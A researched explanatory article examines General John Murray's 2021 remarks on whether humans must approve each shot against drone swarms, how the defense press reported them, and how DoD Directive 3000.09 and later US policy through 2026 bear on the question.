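# Reactions to General John M. Murray's 2021 remarks on autonomous weapons and human control

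## What Murray said in 2021 and how the defense press reported it

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much control people should keep over such weapons. In 2021 General John M. "Mike" Murray of the US Army asked whether one person could approve a hundred separate shots at a hundred incoming drones, and whether anyone needed to when the drones had nobody aboard. Some outlets reported this as a call to relax Pentagon rules. Others also reported the limit he set, that a human must take part in any decision to kill a person.

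Murray, an infantry officer since 1982, set up Army Futures Command in August 2018 and led it until December 2021, according to his National Defense University biography, *Michael "Mike" Murray*. The command directed the Army's modernization until October 2025, when the Army deactivated it and merged it into a new Transformation and Training Command, Breaking Defense reported in *Army sunsets Futures Command, activates Transformation, Training Command* (2025).

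Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets, and no one can step in.

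Officials have used the terms more loosely than that. In early 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop" (ASDNews, *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*, 2021). He said existing policy called for a person somewhere in the decision cycle "to authorize the engagement". That is close to the definition of a human in the loop, and it does not obviously allow for a human on the loop, who can intervene but does not authorize the engagement. Pelini was describing policy and was not answering Murray, but the two men spoke within days of each other about the threat from drone swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate by communicating with one another.

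### January: the "first decision"

Murray raised the matter in an hour-long webinar at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The webinar took place on 25 January, according to CSIS's announcement, *Project Convergence and Army Modernization* (2021), and the Army's account, *AFC highlights Project Convergence, latest initiatives* (Olderog, 2021). Osborn's *Autonomous Weapons May Fire Without Humans .. But Only on Defense* dates it a day late, to 26 January.

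Swarms evidently took up little of the hour. Olderog wrote about Project Convergence, the Army's yearly experiment in using artificial intelligence to link sensors to weapons, and about a scheme to train soldiers as programmers. FedScoop's *Gen. Murray makes pitch to stay the course on Army modernization* covered budgets and the command's six modernization priorities. Neither article mentioned human control over weapons.

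Defense One's *2021 Is the Year the Small Drone Arms Race Heats Up* (2021) includes the longest quotation of Murray's remarks on the subject. It does not name the occasion, but the quotation matches, nearly word for word, those that other outlets took from the webinar. Murray said that against a swarm "a human may be required to make that first decision", but he was "just not sure any human can keep up". He thought the United States could "have some conversations" about how much human involvement it needed for "non-lethal decisions from a human standpoint".

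The "first decision" seems to be the decision to start defending. A machine would then choose which drones to shoot, with what, and in which order. No person would approve each engagement, so a human would not be in the loop. The person who gave the first order would be on the loop if they could still stop the machine and out of it otherwise, but whether they could cannot be determined from the quotation. Murray spoke of "the policy of a human on-the-loop", which does not fit Pelini's account of the rules.

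Soldiers often use "non-lethal" for equipment that is not meant to kill, such as a jammer. Murray's qualifier, "from a human standpoint", suggests he meant a shot that may destroy a drone but kills nobody, because nobody is in it. So he had already limited his question in January to cases where no human life was at stake.

He was also talking mostly about the future. The swarm his command flew at Yuma, Arizona, the previous September had "about eight to ten" drones, and the Army used it mainly to relay communications. Murray said it extended the reach of a simulated division headquarters from the usual 25 to 30 kilometers to almost 70. He told Defense One that swarms were probably already starting to appear in combat, but an attack by hundreds of coordinated drones was a forecast.

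Murray distinguished human decisions from machine decisions more sharply in an interview with Osborn for *A Debate's Brewing Over Allowing AI To Destroy Drone Swarms*, an article in the foreign-policy magazine the *National Interest*. He said a decision that involves another human life is "clearly in the human domain". But when small drones were the only targets, he wondered whether a machine might make "the initial decision about which effectors are used" (the guns, missiles or jammers that act on the target). At the webinar, he had left the initial decision to a person. He may have had two decisions in mind, whether to fight and what to fight with, but he did not say so.

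The interview is undated. Osborn quoted Pelini's remarks in his article about it, so the article dates from about the start of February 2021 or later. Asia Times drew on the *National Interest* and repeated one of Osborn's sentences when it reported Murray's April speech. The interview therefore probably took place in the first months of the year, and Murray may well have described essentially the same limit there before he presented it to a larger audience.

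### April: the lawyer, the swarm and the limit

That audience was attending an online conference on 22 April about the law of war in future conflicts, where Murray gave the opening remarks. Army Futures Command hosted it with the Lieber Institute for Law and Land Warfare at West Point, the US Military Academy. The conference grew out of a war game about the battlefield of 2035, as the Lieber Institute explained in *The Future Character of War and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021).

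Murray began with the role of lawyers in combat decisions. He recalled that as a commander in Afghanistan he had made life-and-death decisions almost daily, standing at a map or a screen with his intelligence, operations and fire-support officers and the unit's lawyer, the staff judge advocate. "The lawyer always got a say," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*. These discussions took time that he expected future commanders would seldom have.

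Murray used a drone swarm to illustrate how little time a unit would have to respond. According to Asia Times, which printed the longest run of quotations from the speech, he described a hundred drones, some armed and others sensing, jamming or directing the rest. He said they may be three kilometers away by the time a unit detects them, and "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard".

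Murray then asked two questions that are easy to confuse. The first was whether a person can pick out which drones matter most and "then make 100 individual engagement decisions." The second was whether it is "even necessary" to have a human in the loop when the weapon's effects fall on "an unmanned platform or against a machine." The first question applies to any fast attack in large numbers, but the second applies only where the targets have no people in them. Without that condition, it becomes a question about killing in general.

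Murray called the question of ability open for debate, but said he "fundamentally" believed there were "nuanced cases where humans just won't be able to keep up". He pointed out that some defenses already fire automatically, such as the C-RAM guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. On the question of need, he said that if the target is a person, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". He described this as "well within our current policies". The Defense Department's main policy on autonomy in weapons was Directive 3000.09.

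Murray's requirement that a human be "in that decision-making process" does not necessarily mean that a person must approve every shot, as a human in the loop would. It could arguably be met by a commander who set the criteria an hour earlier. Murray described a stricter practice at Project Convergence the previous fall, where he said a person had approved each computer-generated order before it went to the guns. Of target-recognition software, he said that "that algorithm just makes a recommendation". Breaking Defense treated the requirement and the practice as the same, which is a reasonable reading of his words.

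The limit also works only if the defender knows that the targets are unmanned. Osborn, writing about the January webinar, imagined sensors that would "determine that the entirety of the threat is unmanned" before any weapon fired. In that scheme, a machine makes the judgment that allows the remaining decisions to be made without a human. In the published quotations, Murray does not discuss whether a person or a machine should make that judgment.

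Murray did not present any of this as settled. He told the conference that the Army is bound by policy that lawmakers set and that now was the time for the debate, which he said was not happening in Russia or China. According to Breaking Defense, he offered no solution to the problem of providing legal advice quickly enough, and the speakers who followed him did not seem to have one either.

### October: "this is Army policy"

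*Project Convergence* (Murray and Hagner, 2021) appeared in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* on 14 October 2021 and described what the Army had learned from the experiment at Yuma. Murray wrote it with Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hagner, who served on his staff. It was the statement Murray had the most time to consider.

Most of the article is about speed. The Army had tested Firestorm, a program that assesses a target and recommends the best weapon to hit it. A traditional call for artillery fire takes 10 to 20 minutes, but Murray and Hagner reported that with Firestorm it took less than 30 seconds. They wrote that they were attentive to concerns about "ensuring there is always a person making the decision—this is Army policy". They called the discussion of humans in and on the loop important, but added that "we first need to prove that we can develop the loop". Their next two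 sentences are in tension with that policy. They wrote that "Future war will occur at machine speed" and that armies able to fight at that speed will have a decisive advantage.

Read literally, "always a person making the decision" is a stricter rule than the one Murray gave at West Point, because it makes no exception for unmanned targets. The article does not mention the hundred drones. This does not show that he had changed his mind, since the passage concerns Firestorm, which helps artillery find targets on the ground, where people are likely to be and where he had always wanted a person to decide. The article also gives weak support for the phrase "this is Army policy." Its footnote cites Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a general study of autonomous weapons, rather than a regulation or directive.

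The article shows how Murray thought speed and human control could coexist. Software would shorten every step before the decision, which a person would still make. This is plausible for a single artillery mission, since human approval adds only seconds to a process that once took many minutes. The article doesn't discuss the harder case of a hundred simultaneous targets.

### What the outlets reported

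Murray did not announce the limit until April, so the reporters who covered the webinar could not have quoted it. Some of them reported that his question concerned non-lethal decisions, and others did not.

Military.com's story began with the claim that the Pentagon "may have to relax its rules on human control" over AI combat systems to defeat swarms. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted the story's first three paragraphs as *To Defeat Enemy Drone Swarms*, and they do not limit the claim to unmanned targets. The Defense Post's *US General Suggests Human Control Over AI Not Always Possible* made the same claim the day after the webinar, also without that limit. It reported that the Defense Department had always insisted on human control "when firing deadly weapons" and that a general now doubted this was possible, but it did not mention that he was asking about shots that kill nobody.

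Defense One printed the restriction in Murray's own words but introduced them as a prediction that armies would have to rethink "meaningful human control". Murray does not use that phrase in the quotation. The British group Article 36 proposed it as a standard in 2013, and campaigners for a treaty adopted it.

Osborn also quoted the words "non-lethal decisions" and built his article on them. His headline, that autonomous weapons may fire without humans "only on defense", is his own reading, though an understandable one because Murray's examples were all defensive. Murray distinguished targets with people in them from targets without. His rule would therefore let an army attack an enemy's robotic vehicles with autonomous weapons, since this kills nobody, but it would require a human to take part in an air-defense battery's decision to shoot down a crewed bomber.

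Reporters who covered the West Point conference knew about the limit. Breaking Defense led with the vanishing lawyer and reported both the restriction to an "unmanned platform" and the limit, with enough of the surrounding argument to show how the two were related. Asia Times also reported both, after opening by telling readers that the rules on human control "might need to be relaxed".

Army Times kept the restriction ("an unmanned system") but left out the limit. Its article was about the law of war in 2035, and it treated the swarm as the easy case before turning to a less clear one, an armored vehicle that disguises its electronic signature as that of a city bus. The Association of the United States Army (AUSA), a private group that supports the Army, also kept the restriction and left out the limit in *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority*, but it added Murray's remark that the Army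 is bound by the policy lawmakers set. Inside Defense opened with commanders who have no time to consult lawyers and with Murray's belief that "humans just can't keep up with the speed of engagement", and that opening included neither the restriction nor the limit.

*Arming AI* (2021), published on 17 May by American Grit, a site for soldiers and veterans, shortened Murray's remark the most. It quoted him as asking "Is it even necessary to have a human in the loop?", with a question mark where he had gone on to speak of unmanned targets. It then invited readers to comment on whether AI should control weaponry, a much broader question than Murray's.

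| Outlet | Event | Leading claim | Restriction to unmanned or non-lethal cases | Limit on killing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military.com, via Lifeboat Foundation | January | Pentagon may have to relax its rules | Not in the opening | Announced in April |
| The Defense Post | January | Human control may not always be possible | No | Announced in April |
| Defense One | January | The small-drone arms race is heating up | Yes | Announced in April |
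| Osborn | January | Weapons may fire without humans, only on defense | Yes | Announced in April |
| Inside Defense | April | War may move too fast to consult lawyers | Not in the opening | Not in the opening |
| Breaking Defense | April | There may be no time to consult lawyers | Yes | Yes |
| Army Times | April | Fast warfare will challenge the laws of war | Yes | No |
| AUSA | April | Commanders will be racing for speed | Yes | No |
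| Asia Times | April | Rules might need to be relaxed | Yes | Yes |
| American Grit | April | Asks whether AI should control weapons | No | No |

The word "relax" seems to have come from the reporters. Military.com and The Defense Post used it in paraphrase, and Asia Times, which listed Military.com among its sources, probably picked it up there. In the quotations that Defense One and Breaking Defense printed, Murray asked for conversations and placed his own limit within existing policy. The paraphrase had some basis, but the answer Murray was leaning toward would have required loosening Pentagon rules only if they required a person to approve every engagement, including one against an empty drone.

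## Whether Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons stood in the way

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons did not require a person to approve each shot, although reporters who wrote that the Pentagon might have to relax its rules implied that they did. Those rules were in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed in November 2012. The version in force when Murray spoke included 2017 amendments that only updated titles and references. It did not ban outright any weapons that could fire without human approval. Some were allowed under ordinary procedures, and others needed permission from three senior officials.

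### What the directive required in 2021

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does. Autonomous weapons include human-supervised systems, whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and weapons that nobody can interrupt. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. A human-supervised system therefore has a human on the loop, and a semi-autonomous one roughly has a human in the loop, although the directive does not use the word "loop".

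The match is rough because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon could select "specific target groups" as well as single targets. Software could then rank the targets and time the shots, so even the category with the most human control did not require separate approval for each shot.

The Pentagon directive required designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not define "appropriate". In a white paper of August 2018, the US government called it a flexible term and said the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander who decides where and when to switch on an air-defense gun is arguably exercising judgment over the use of force, even without seeing the individual drones.

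Autonomous weapons normally needed approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both before formal development and again before fielding. These officials had to check, among other things, that the weapon left room for human judgment and that it would finish an engagement in the time its commander intended or, if it could not, would stop or ask for more human input. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive every requirement except the legal review.

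The Department of Defense exempted three groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whether lethal or not;
- human-supervised autonomous weapons for local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if they protected a manned installation or were on board the manned vehicle, ship or aircraft they protected, and if they did not select humans as targets;
- autonomous weapons, supervised or not, that used non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

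The Pentagon had made an exception for something very like Murray's problem more than eight years before he raised it. The exception covered defense against saturation attacks, which send more targets than the defenders can easily handle, such as a hundred drones arriving together. Exempt weapons still had to go through testing, legal review and the ordinary purchasing process.

### Four cases

Suppose a gun defends a staffed base against 100 drones. It picks its own targets and fires without approval for each shot, while a soldier watches and can stop it. The gun is autonomous because nobody selects its targets after activation, and it is human-supervised because the soldier can end the engagement. The base is a manned installation, the attack is fast and large, and the targets are not people. The gun would therefore have met every condition of the local-defense exemption, and the Army could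 have developed and fielded it without senior review.

The directive required only that an operator be able to intervene before the damage became unacceptable, not that the operator assess each target. A soldier might therefore meet the requirement even if they could not assess 100 engagements in half a minute. Stopping a gun that has turned toward a friendly aircraft, for example, takes one decision, though the soldier still has to notice in time.

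Without a soldier supervising it, the same gun would have needed senior approval before development and again before fielding, because the local-defense exemption covered only supervised weapons. A commander could not avoid this by leaving the console empty, since the directive barred combatant commanders from using a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. The three officials could still have approved it. If the weapon jammed the drones instead of shooting them, it might have needed no senior review even without a supervisor. Murray apparently used "non-lethal" to mean destroying a drone with nobody aboard, which would be kinetic force and outside the exemption for jamming. If he meant jamming, the Pentagon had already exempted some of what he was asking about.

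A mobile unit in the open is the hardest case, and perhaps the closest to the one Murray described in April, with drones three kilometers away and no time to gather around a map. A supervised gun on a crewed vehicle could defend that vehicle without senior review, but defending the next truck or soldiers on foot was not "onboard defense". A column halted in a field is not obviously an "installation" either, though the directive did not define the word. On a plain reading, a gun that defended more than its own vehicle needed senior review, so the claim that the rules were an obstacle has some merit in this case.

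If an officer selected the approaching swarm as a target group, and software only ranked the drones and timed the shots, the weapon could arguably have counted as semi-autonomous. It would then have needed no senior review, wherever the unit was. Murray suggested something close to this in January, when he said a human might have to make "that first decision". The argument is weaker if more drones arrive later, because the officer would not have selected them.

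The local-defense exemption did not cover systems that selected people as targets, even under human supervision. Such systems needed senior review, but the reviewers could approve them. Murray ruled them out unless a human took part in the decision, so his limit on killing people was stricter than the Pentagon's rule. His limit may also have been stricter for attacks on crewed bombers, because the exemption arguably let a supervised air-defense battery select and fire at one on its own.

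### Why people read the policy as stricter than its text

Colonel Pelini, the counter-drone official, said in early 2021 that policy required a human in the decision cycle "at some point" to authorize the engagement. That phrase is loose enough to include a commander who switches on a gun when the swarm appears. If he meant that a person must authorize each engagement, he was describing a stricter rule than the one that applied to the supervised gun at a base.

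His other remark, that "we don't have the authority" to have a human out of the loop, may have been accurate in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The outlet reasoned that either no program had needed the review or officials had waived it. If that was still so in 2021, no weapon had passed the review, and fielding the first would have required several senior signatures. An officer could easily describe that as having no authority, even though such weapons were unapproved rather than banned.

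Many others made the same mistake. Lawfare, a site that covers national security law, described a "widespread misperception", inside and outside the Pentagon, that the directive banned certain kinds of weapons. Shortly before the 2023 update, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* argued that the policy needed an update but not a broad rewrite. By then, one of the three posts responsible for approving weapons no longer existed. Both Lawfare and CSIS were writing about the directive in general, not answering Murray.

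The vagueness of the standard probably contributed to the confusion. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, said in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?* that it set out a process for reviewing weapons but did not settle the department's overall policy on autonomy and human control. The directive gave no general answer on whether a soldier had to be in the loop or on it, and some people seem to have assumed one. The Army's own practice may have added to the confusion. Murray and Hagner wrote that "always a person making the decision" was Army policy, and a service can keep more human control than the department requires.

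### What changed in January 2023

The Pentagon replaced the directive on 25 January 2023, two years after Murray's webinar. Michael Horowitz, who directed the office responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system. He was right about the supervised gun at a base, but the change for mobile units was larger than his description suggests.

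The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) extended the local-defense exemption to "networked defense". The exemption now covers a supervised weapon that protects a base from another location, or that protects crewed vehicles other than the one carrying it. The department also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, and did not limit this new exemption to time-critical or saturation attacks. The old text excluded humans as targets, while the new text instead limits these exemptions to "materiel targets", meaning equipment.

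| Weapon | 2012 text | 2023 text | Murray in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun defending a staffed base against drones | No senior review | No senior review | Open to it |
| The same gun with no supervisor | Senior review | Senior review | Unclear |
| Supervised gun defending the crewed vehicle that carries it against drones | No senior review | No senior review | Open to it |
| Supervised gun defending other crewed vehicles against drones | Senior review | No senior review | Open to it |
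| Supervised gun defending soldiers on foot against drones | Senior review | Probably senior review | Open to it |
| Autonomous weapon that selects people | Senior review | Senior review | Ruled out unless a human takes part |

The Department of Defense also defined a "specific target group", giving a particular flight of enemy aircraft as an example. A general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not count. The definition supports the argument that an officer can select a whole swarm with one decision, but it would not cover an order to shoot any drone that appears.

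Other changes made the review more demanding. An already approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or intended targets change substantially. A working group now advises the reviewers, and weapons that use AI must comply with the department's ethical principles for AI. But the waiver clause became broader on paper because it no longer excludes the legal review from what can be waived, although another paragraph still requires the services to carry one out.

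The revised directive kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity in the 2012 text. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic made the same criticism and objected that officials could waive a review they appeared never to have used. Neither group was replying to Murray, but the ambiguity bears on his case. People who think human judgment means approving each shot and people who think it means switching on the gun can both claim the text supports them.

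### US policy in December 2026

Congress has since tightened its oversight of the directive without deciding how much human control a weapon needs. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defense secretary to report any change to the directive to the defense committees within 30 days. A later provision, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, also requires the secretary to notify Congress of waivers.

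The Trump administration wants a faster policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it.

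On 5 June President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. The order does not specify how large a role people should have in firing decisions.

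A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, objected to the timetable in a letter to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to use their judgment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports his warning that weakening the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that an adversary might trigger such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

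Others disagreed about what a revision should cover. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* called for a wider definition that would count software itself as a weapon system if it selects targets and decides when to strike. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the revised directive. If it has not, the 2023 text still applies.

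Hegseth is reorganizing how the military buys and uses drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that he issued guidance in November to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. The guidance concerns the ordinary process of buying and fielding weapons, which even a gun exempt from senior review has to go through. That process was probably a bigger obstacle than Directive 3000.09 for the supervised gun at a base.

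On 30 September Hegseth had also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command directs forces from several services. An internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the new command to begin operating and described its mission as integrating the services and industry to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation did not come.

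The new Autonomous Warfare Command would not by itself change who has to approve a shot. Its head would be a combatant commander, and under the 2023 directive combatant commanders may not use a weapon outside the exemptions without senior approval.

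## The case that humans are too slow to approve each shot

Murray asked whether a human was needed because he doubted that one could judge 100 drones in the time available. If a person could do so comfortably, the Army would have little reason to let a gun choose its own targets, whatever Directive 3000.09 allowed. Few people who replied to Murray took up this argument. Most who have made it were writing about swarms, drone defense or the war in Ukraine, and did not mention him.

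Robert J. Marks, an engineer and swarm intelligence expert at Baylor University, supported Murray by name. Mind Matters' *Marks*, an article from May 2021, set his views beside Murray's question about the 100 drones. Marks had already argued in a book, *The Case for Killer Robots*, that when two swarms fight, each drone needs "reaction times in the milliseconds". People cannot react that fast for one drone, he wrote, let alone for hundreds. He compared the fight to two gunslingers on Main Street, where the slower one usually dies.

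Marks accepted that autonomous weapons, like all weapons, are dangerous. He thought the danger came from a weapon failing to "do what it was designed to do and no more", and his safeguards were careful design, extensive testing and expert users.

Murray had visited Marks's laboratory, and Marks said he was impressed that the general cared about practical results and not about how many papers a professor had published. His comments do not address Murray's distinction between shooting at machines and shooting at people, and the article leaves out Murray's limit on killing people. Its headline, about "autonomous killer robots", covers far more than Murray had proposed. But Marks's example of two drone swarms shooting at each other falls within the cases Murray was asking about.

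### One second for each drone

A soldier defending a position has more than milliseconds to respond. Murray specified 100 drones and a distance of three kilometers but no speed, so the table is an illustration based on assumed speeds. It also assumes that all the drones fly straight in together and that the defenders lose no time aiming or firing.

| Assumed speed | Time to cover 3 km | Time per drone, one person deciding | Time per drone, ten people deciding |
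|---|---|---|---|
| 22 meters per second (50 mph) | 134 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 30 meters per second | 100 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| 100 meters per second | 30 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 3 seconds |

In one second, a person can press a button but can hardly look at a radar track, consider whether it might be a friendly drone, and decide. A third of a second barely allows a reaction. The real margins would be smaller, since a crew also has to aim and fire and wants to hit the drones well before they arrive.

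More people would help, but they would have to agree on who shoots at which drone. In *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy*, Casey (2025), an Army major, wrote that even highly proficient vehicle crews would struggle against dozens of independent drones, and that coordinating several machine guns against one fast target takes time and significant effort. He was considering drones that fly at roughly 10 to 50 miles per hour, no faster than the slowest in the table.

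If a person instead makes one decision about the whole swarm and software divides up the targets, that person has 100 seconds at the middle speed and 30 at the highest. Air defenders already work at roughly this pace. Patriot missile crews defending Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against Iran had about "120 seconds to either succeed or fail", according to an account in The War Zone.

The arithmetic shows only that one person is too slow to approve 100 shots individually. That person may still be quick enough to approve the engagement as a whole, which is close to the "first decision" that Murray left to a human in January. But to give a single approval, the officer must be confident that everything in the group is hostile and unmanned, and a mistake could be repeated in every shot.

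### From single drones to the swarm

Paul Scharre made the general argument six years before Murray spoke, writing in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) that as a swarm grows, human control must shift from its individual members to the swarm as a whole. He called this "the big paradigm shift" in *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, an interview with the Army magazine Army AL&T. A commander gives one order to 50, 100 or 1,000 drones, so the number makes little difference to the commander.

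Scharre's argument about commanding one's own swarm also applies to Murray's question about shooting down someone else's, because both tasks are limited by how many things a person can attend to at once. A set of networked guns, like a swarm, is a group that somebody has to direct.

How much control one order gives depends on how the group works. Scharre described four arrangements:

- a central planner gives each drone its task;
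- squad-level controllers direct small groups and answer to higher ones;
- the drones settle tasks among themselves by voting or bidding;
- each drone simply reacts to those around it, like a bird in a flock.

Less centralized swarms can react faster and withstand jamming better, but a commander may be unable to predict what a fully decentralized swarm will do. The kind of swarm that best supports Marks's argument about speed is therefore the hardest to test against his condition that a weapon do no more than its designers intended.

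Scharre still saw a role for people in approving attacks. He suggested that if a swarm is too much for one person, one controller could monitor the vehicles, another could set goals, and a third could approve "specific high-risk actions, like use of force".

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, called the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead". Such approval needs a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and he argued that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He wants commanders to decide beforehand what a system may attack, mark the permitted area on a map and set a time limit. A drone that flew into a zone with a hospital would switch to a stricter mode by itself, even if its link were jammed. Commanders of warships with the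 Aegis air-defense system already choose among preset programs instead of approving each intercept.

Carey also argued that an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds is only adding a signature, not exercising judgment. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a person to approve every drone, because 100 one-second approvals may involve less thought than one half-minute decision. But Carey's scheme also covers attacks on people, which Murray's limit would rule out unless choosing the program and drawing the map count as taking part in the decision to kill.

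Deveraux (2026) went further, arguing in a monograph that humans are "always in control" of lethal autonomous weapons because humans design the weapons, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Almost any weapon would be under human control by that standard, so it doesn't help in choosing between one approval and 100.

### Guns that can already fire by themselves

To support his case, Murray first noted that the Army's C-RAM guns can already fire automatically at incoming rounds. C-RAM "engages off a radar hit", he said in the speech that Asia Times quoted at length. If it detects a conflict in its radar picture, it shuts down until the conflict clears.

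The gun can do this, but in practice the Army has kept a human in the loop. Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, an article on the Army's website, described a human operator certifying the target. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, wrote that C-RAM can destroy targets without supervision, but that doctrine requires a person to authorize each one to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. The Army credits C-RAM with more than 375 intercepts and no friendly-fire losses, but if crews followed that doctrine, a person approved each target.

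C-RAM therefore fits Murray's argument poorly. Soldiers under mortar fire have only seconds to take cover, yet an operator still has time to certify the target. People can evidently keep up with very fast weapons when few arrive at once, and the difficulty with a swarm is the number of drones. C-RAM has also fired at a single drone, at Al Asad Air Base in Iraq. A June 2021 photo caption from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, identifies the soldier who was manning the gun.

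The Navy's Phalanx, the ship-mounted gun on which the Army based C-RAM, fits Murray's point better. In automatic mode, its computer selects a threat, engages it and assesses whether the threat was destroyed, according to a naval training text on Integrated Publishing's site. In manual mode, the computer recommends and an operator fires. Automatic engagement is much older than either gun. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, traced it to a Second World War homing torpedo in a paper for CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. The paper came out six days after Murray's West Point speech, but Work was arguing for new principles on using such weapons, not replying to Murray.

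Phalanx guns have caused accidents under both human and automatic control, according to a history of such guns in Asia Times (2021). In 1991 a Phalanx in automatic mode on USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of radar decoys and hit the battleship USS *Missouri*, causing no casualties. In 1996 the crew of the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* opened fire too early and shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target.

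### The 98.8% and the 80%

Murray also supported his case by comparing the accuracy of gunners and algorithms. He said the Army used to test tank gunners with flash cards of vehicles, and if a 19-year-old got 80% right, it trusted that soldier with a 120-millimeter cannon. Algorithms on the Army's experimental platforms, he said, could now reach "about 98.8% accuracy".

The two figures measure different things. The 80% was the Army's pass mark for telling a T-72 from an Abrams on a card, and the average gunner may have scored much higher. The 98.8% was a result that software "can get to", but in the published quotations Murray does not describe the images, the number of vehicle types or what counted as an error. In The National Interest's *The Bradley Fighting Vehicle Is Getting a Deadly Upgrade*, he described the algorithm as deciding whether something "is a target or not a target", which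 is a different task from naming its model. A fair comparison would test soldiers and software on the same pictures.

Neither figure applies to combat without further evidence. Murray was more careful in that interview, where he said 98% was "not unimaginable" if the Army trained the algorithm properly on uncorrupted data. The same article quotes an Army request to industry that listed unpredictable surroundings, targets partly hidden in tree lines, and too little relevant data as obstacles. After he retired, Murray put the figure at 99% in a conversation with Osborn (2024) and warned that enemies "will try to spoof algorithms".

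Even if the 98.8% figure is correct, the software could produce many false alarms. Suppose it is that accurate for both targets and non-targets, and it scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are enemy vehicles. It would find about 99 of the vehicles and wrongly flag about 119 other objects, so more than half its alarms would be false. A soldier who was right 80% of the time would wrongly flag 1,980 objects. The software would still be far more accurate than the soldier, but few commanders would let it fire without a human check.

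In late 2025 the Army was still working on basic target recognition. Breaking Defense's *'That's a tank'* (2025) reported that the 4th Infantry Division had spent a week training its models on old vehicles that it uses as firing-range targets. The system was good at identifying one target, and the next step was to tell several apart. It left some cases for a human to decide.

The numbers also concern tanks, which usually have crews. Murray wanted a person to make those decisions anyway, and he presented the algorithm as an adviser to the gunner. The 98.8% figure supports giving gunners better advice, but it is little evidence that a gun can distinguish 100 drones from a passing helicopter.

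### Rivals who may not hold back

Murray also argued that the United States needed to be fast, saying of speed and "decision dominance" that "this is not something you want to be second or third in". Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who oversaw the Army's new combat vehicles, told the National Interest that "our enemies may shoot on 'detect.' We shoot on 'identify.'"

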